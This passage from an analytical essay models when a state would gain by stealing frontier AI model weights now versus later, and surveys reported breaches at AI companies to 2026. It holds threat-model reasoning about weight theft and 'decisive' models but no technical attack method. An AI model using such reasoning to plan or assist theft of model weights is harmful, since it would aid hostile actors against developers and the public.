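The real risk is probably higher than 15%, because the government might find out after more than a month and a company could close one way in without reaching level 5. If every theft noticed within a month ended the thief's access, the risk would be 47%. Even at that risk, a thief that put the chance of a decisive model at 25% should steal twice if it can. The polls are small, but they suggest that only a state fairly confident that a threshold is coming has good reason not to steal today's model.

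If later thefts are likely to succeed despite tighter security, a state can steal early and keep stealing, and which model it takes matters much less. The choice matters most if companies respond to a theft so effectively that the thief never gets in again.

### Using a model early and arriving late

The rule still leaves out what the state could do with today's model while it waited. A model that makes research 1.5 times as fast would let the state make nine months of progress in six, a gain of three months. The gain is smaller for a state that has good models of its own. On Dean's forecasts, DeepCent's own AI already made its algorithms research 1.15 times as fast in December 2025. Going from 1.15 to 1.5 would add about two months of algorithms research over six months, or about one month of overall progress if algorithms account for half of overall progress.

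An early theft would give the state only a small advantage, and not for long, because free models would usually catch up with the stolen one within a year. But it would also give the state practice. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February and takes until August to test it, deploy it and train it further. A state that had already learned to run and modify a frontier model might get the next one working sooner, which could matter if that model was decisive.

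Suppose all these early uses raise the value of today's model by 50%. To justify waiting three generations, the later model would then have to be worth 4.4 times what today's model was worth before that increase, instead of 2.9 times. The chance that the decisive model will exist would have to be above about 18%, instead of 10%.

A thief that waits may also arrive too late, since the owner of a decisive model has no reason to delay using it until rivals have copied it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner will have used its advantage before the theft, and that the stolen model would then be worth only as much as today's. For waiting to be worthwhile, q must then be at least 20% instead of 10%. If the chance of arriving too late is 90%, the thief gains nothing by waiting, even if it is certain that the decisive model will come.

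A very fast intelligence explosion makes this worse, because a stolen model falls further behind while the thief gets it working. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary progress on algorithms every week by September 2027. A state that stole its model then and took a month to run it would already be about four years of ordinary progress behind. Faster generations would, however, make it easier for the thief to keep its access while it waited. If they arrived every month instead of every six months, a company would have less time between models to improve its security. A thief with an even chance of keeping its access for a year would have about an 84% chance of keeping it for three generations, so the third model would need to be worth only 1.2 times as much as today's to justify waiting.

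All these calculations use average values, but a government may care more about avoiding the worst outcome. If it fears domination above all, it might save its one theft for the model most likely to let a rival dominate it. Or it might steal now, because the worst outcome of waiting is to face a rival's decisive model having stolen nothing. Today's model would offer some protection only if it helped the state build defences or a better model in time.

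### What the public record can tell us

By early December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Around the start of October, Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported in an article published in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights by anyone had come to light, although OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of distillation. The article was about letters from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman and senior member of the House committee on China, asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. Khanna warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click. Since he had to ask for the data, the companies may know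 of attempts that the public doesn't.

In the publicly known breaches, intruders mostly reached messages, documents and code. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly reached model weights, according to Lebanon24's summary of a Vox report. The security researchers who got into OpenAI's systems in July reached its main store of code, but the company told Reuters that it keeps the weights elsewhere. NDTV reports that later in October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had got into Anthropic's internal Slack channels.

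The closest case to a theft of weights involved Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that intruders accessed partly built models in some cases. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and the report does not connect the intruders to a state.

Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* says Chinese state groups mainly seek long-term, stealthy access to the government and infrastructure networks of rival countries. Many experts believe that China keeps some of this access in reserve for a conflict. A state used to working this way could keep similar access inside an AI company while it waited for a better model. But it could also use that access to collect algorithmic secrets for years, so even a confirmed intrusion wouldn't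 prove that it was waiting for a particular model.

The record is equally consistent with failed attempts. According to the same article, Google's researchers found in September 2026 that Chinese actors had targeted proprietary AI research and models, both at AI companies and at organisations that use AI. Some of them may have tried to steal frontier weights and failed. A company that stops an attempt has little reason to announce it, since the attacker would then learn what the company had noticed.

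Perhaps no state has wanted the weights badly enough to try. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) noted little evidence that the AI of the time posed a significant national security risk. A state that agreed had no reason to risk losing valuable access. Since then, distillation has offered an easier route. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. But a patient thief would also distil, to keep its own models close to the frontier while saving the theft for later.

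A successful theft might also have stayed secret. In 2023, OpenAI told its staff about the intruder who had accessed its internal messages, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI. CryptoSlate, relaying a New York Times report, says the executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from the Times more than a year later. A company might find it harder to stay quiet about stolen weights, but its government could also want secrecy, for example to hide how it had learned of the theft.

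Suppose there is a 50% chance that the American government or the company would have noticed a theft by now, and a 50% chance that whoever noticed would have told the public. The public would then not know about three out of four thefts. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that a theft had already happened should lower that only to about 16% after finding no confirmed case.
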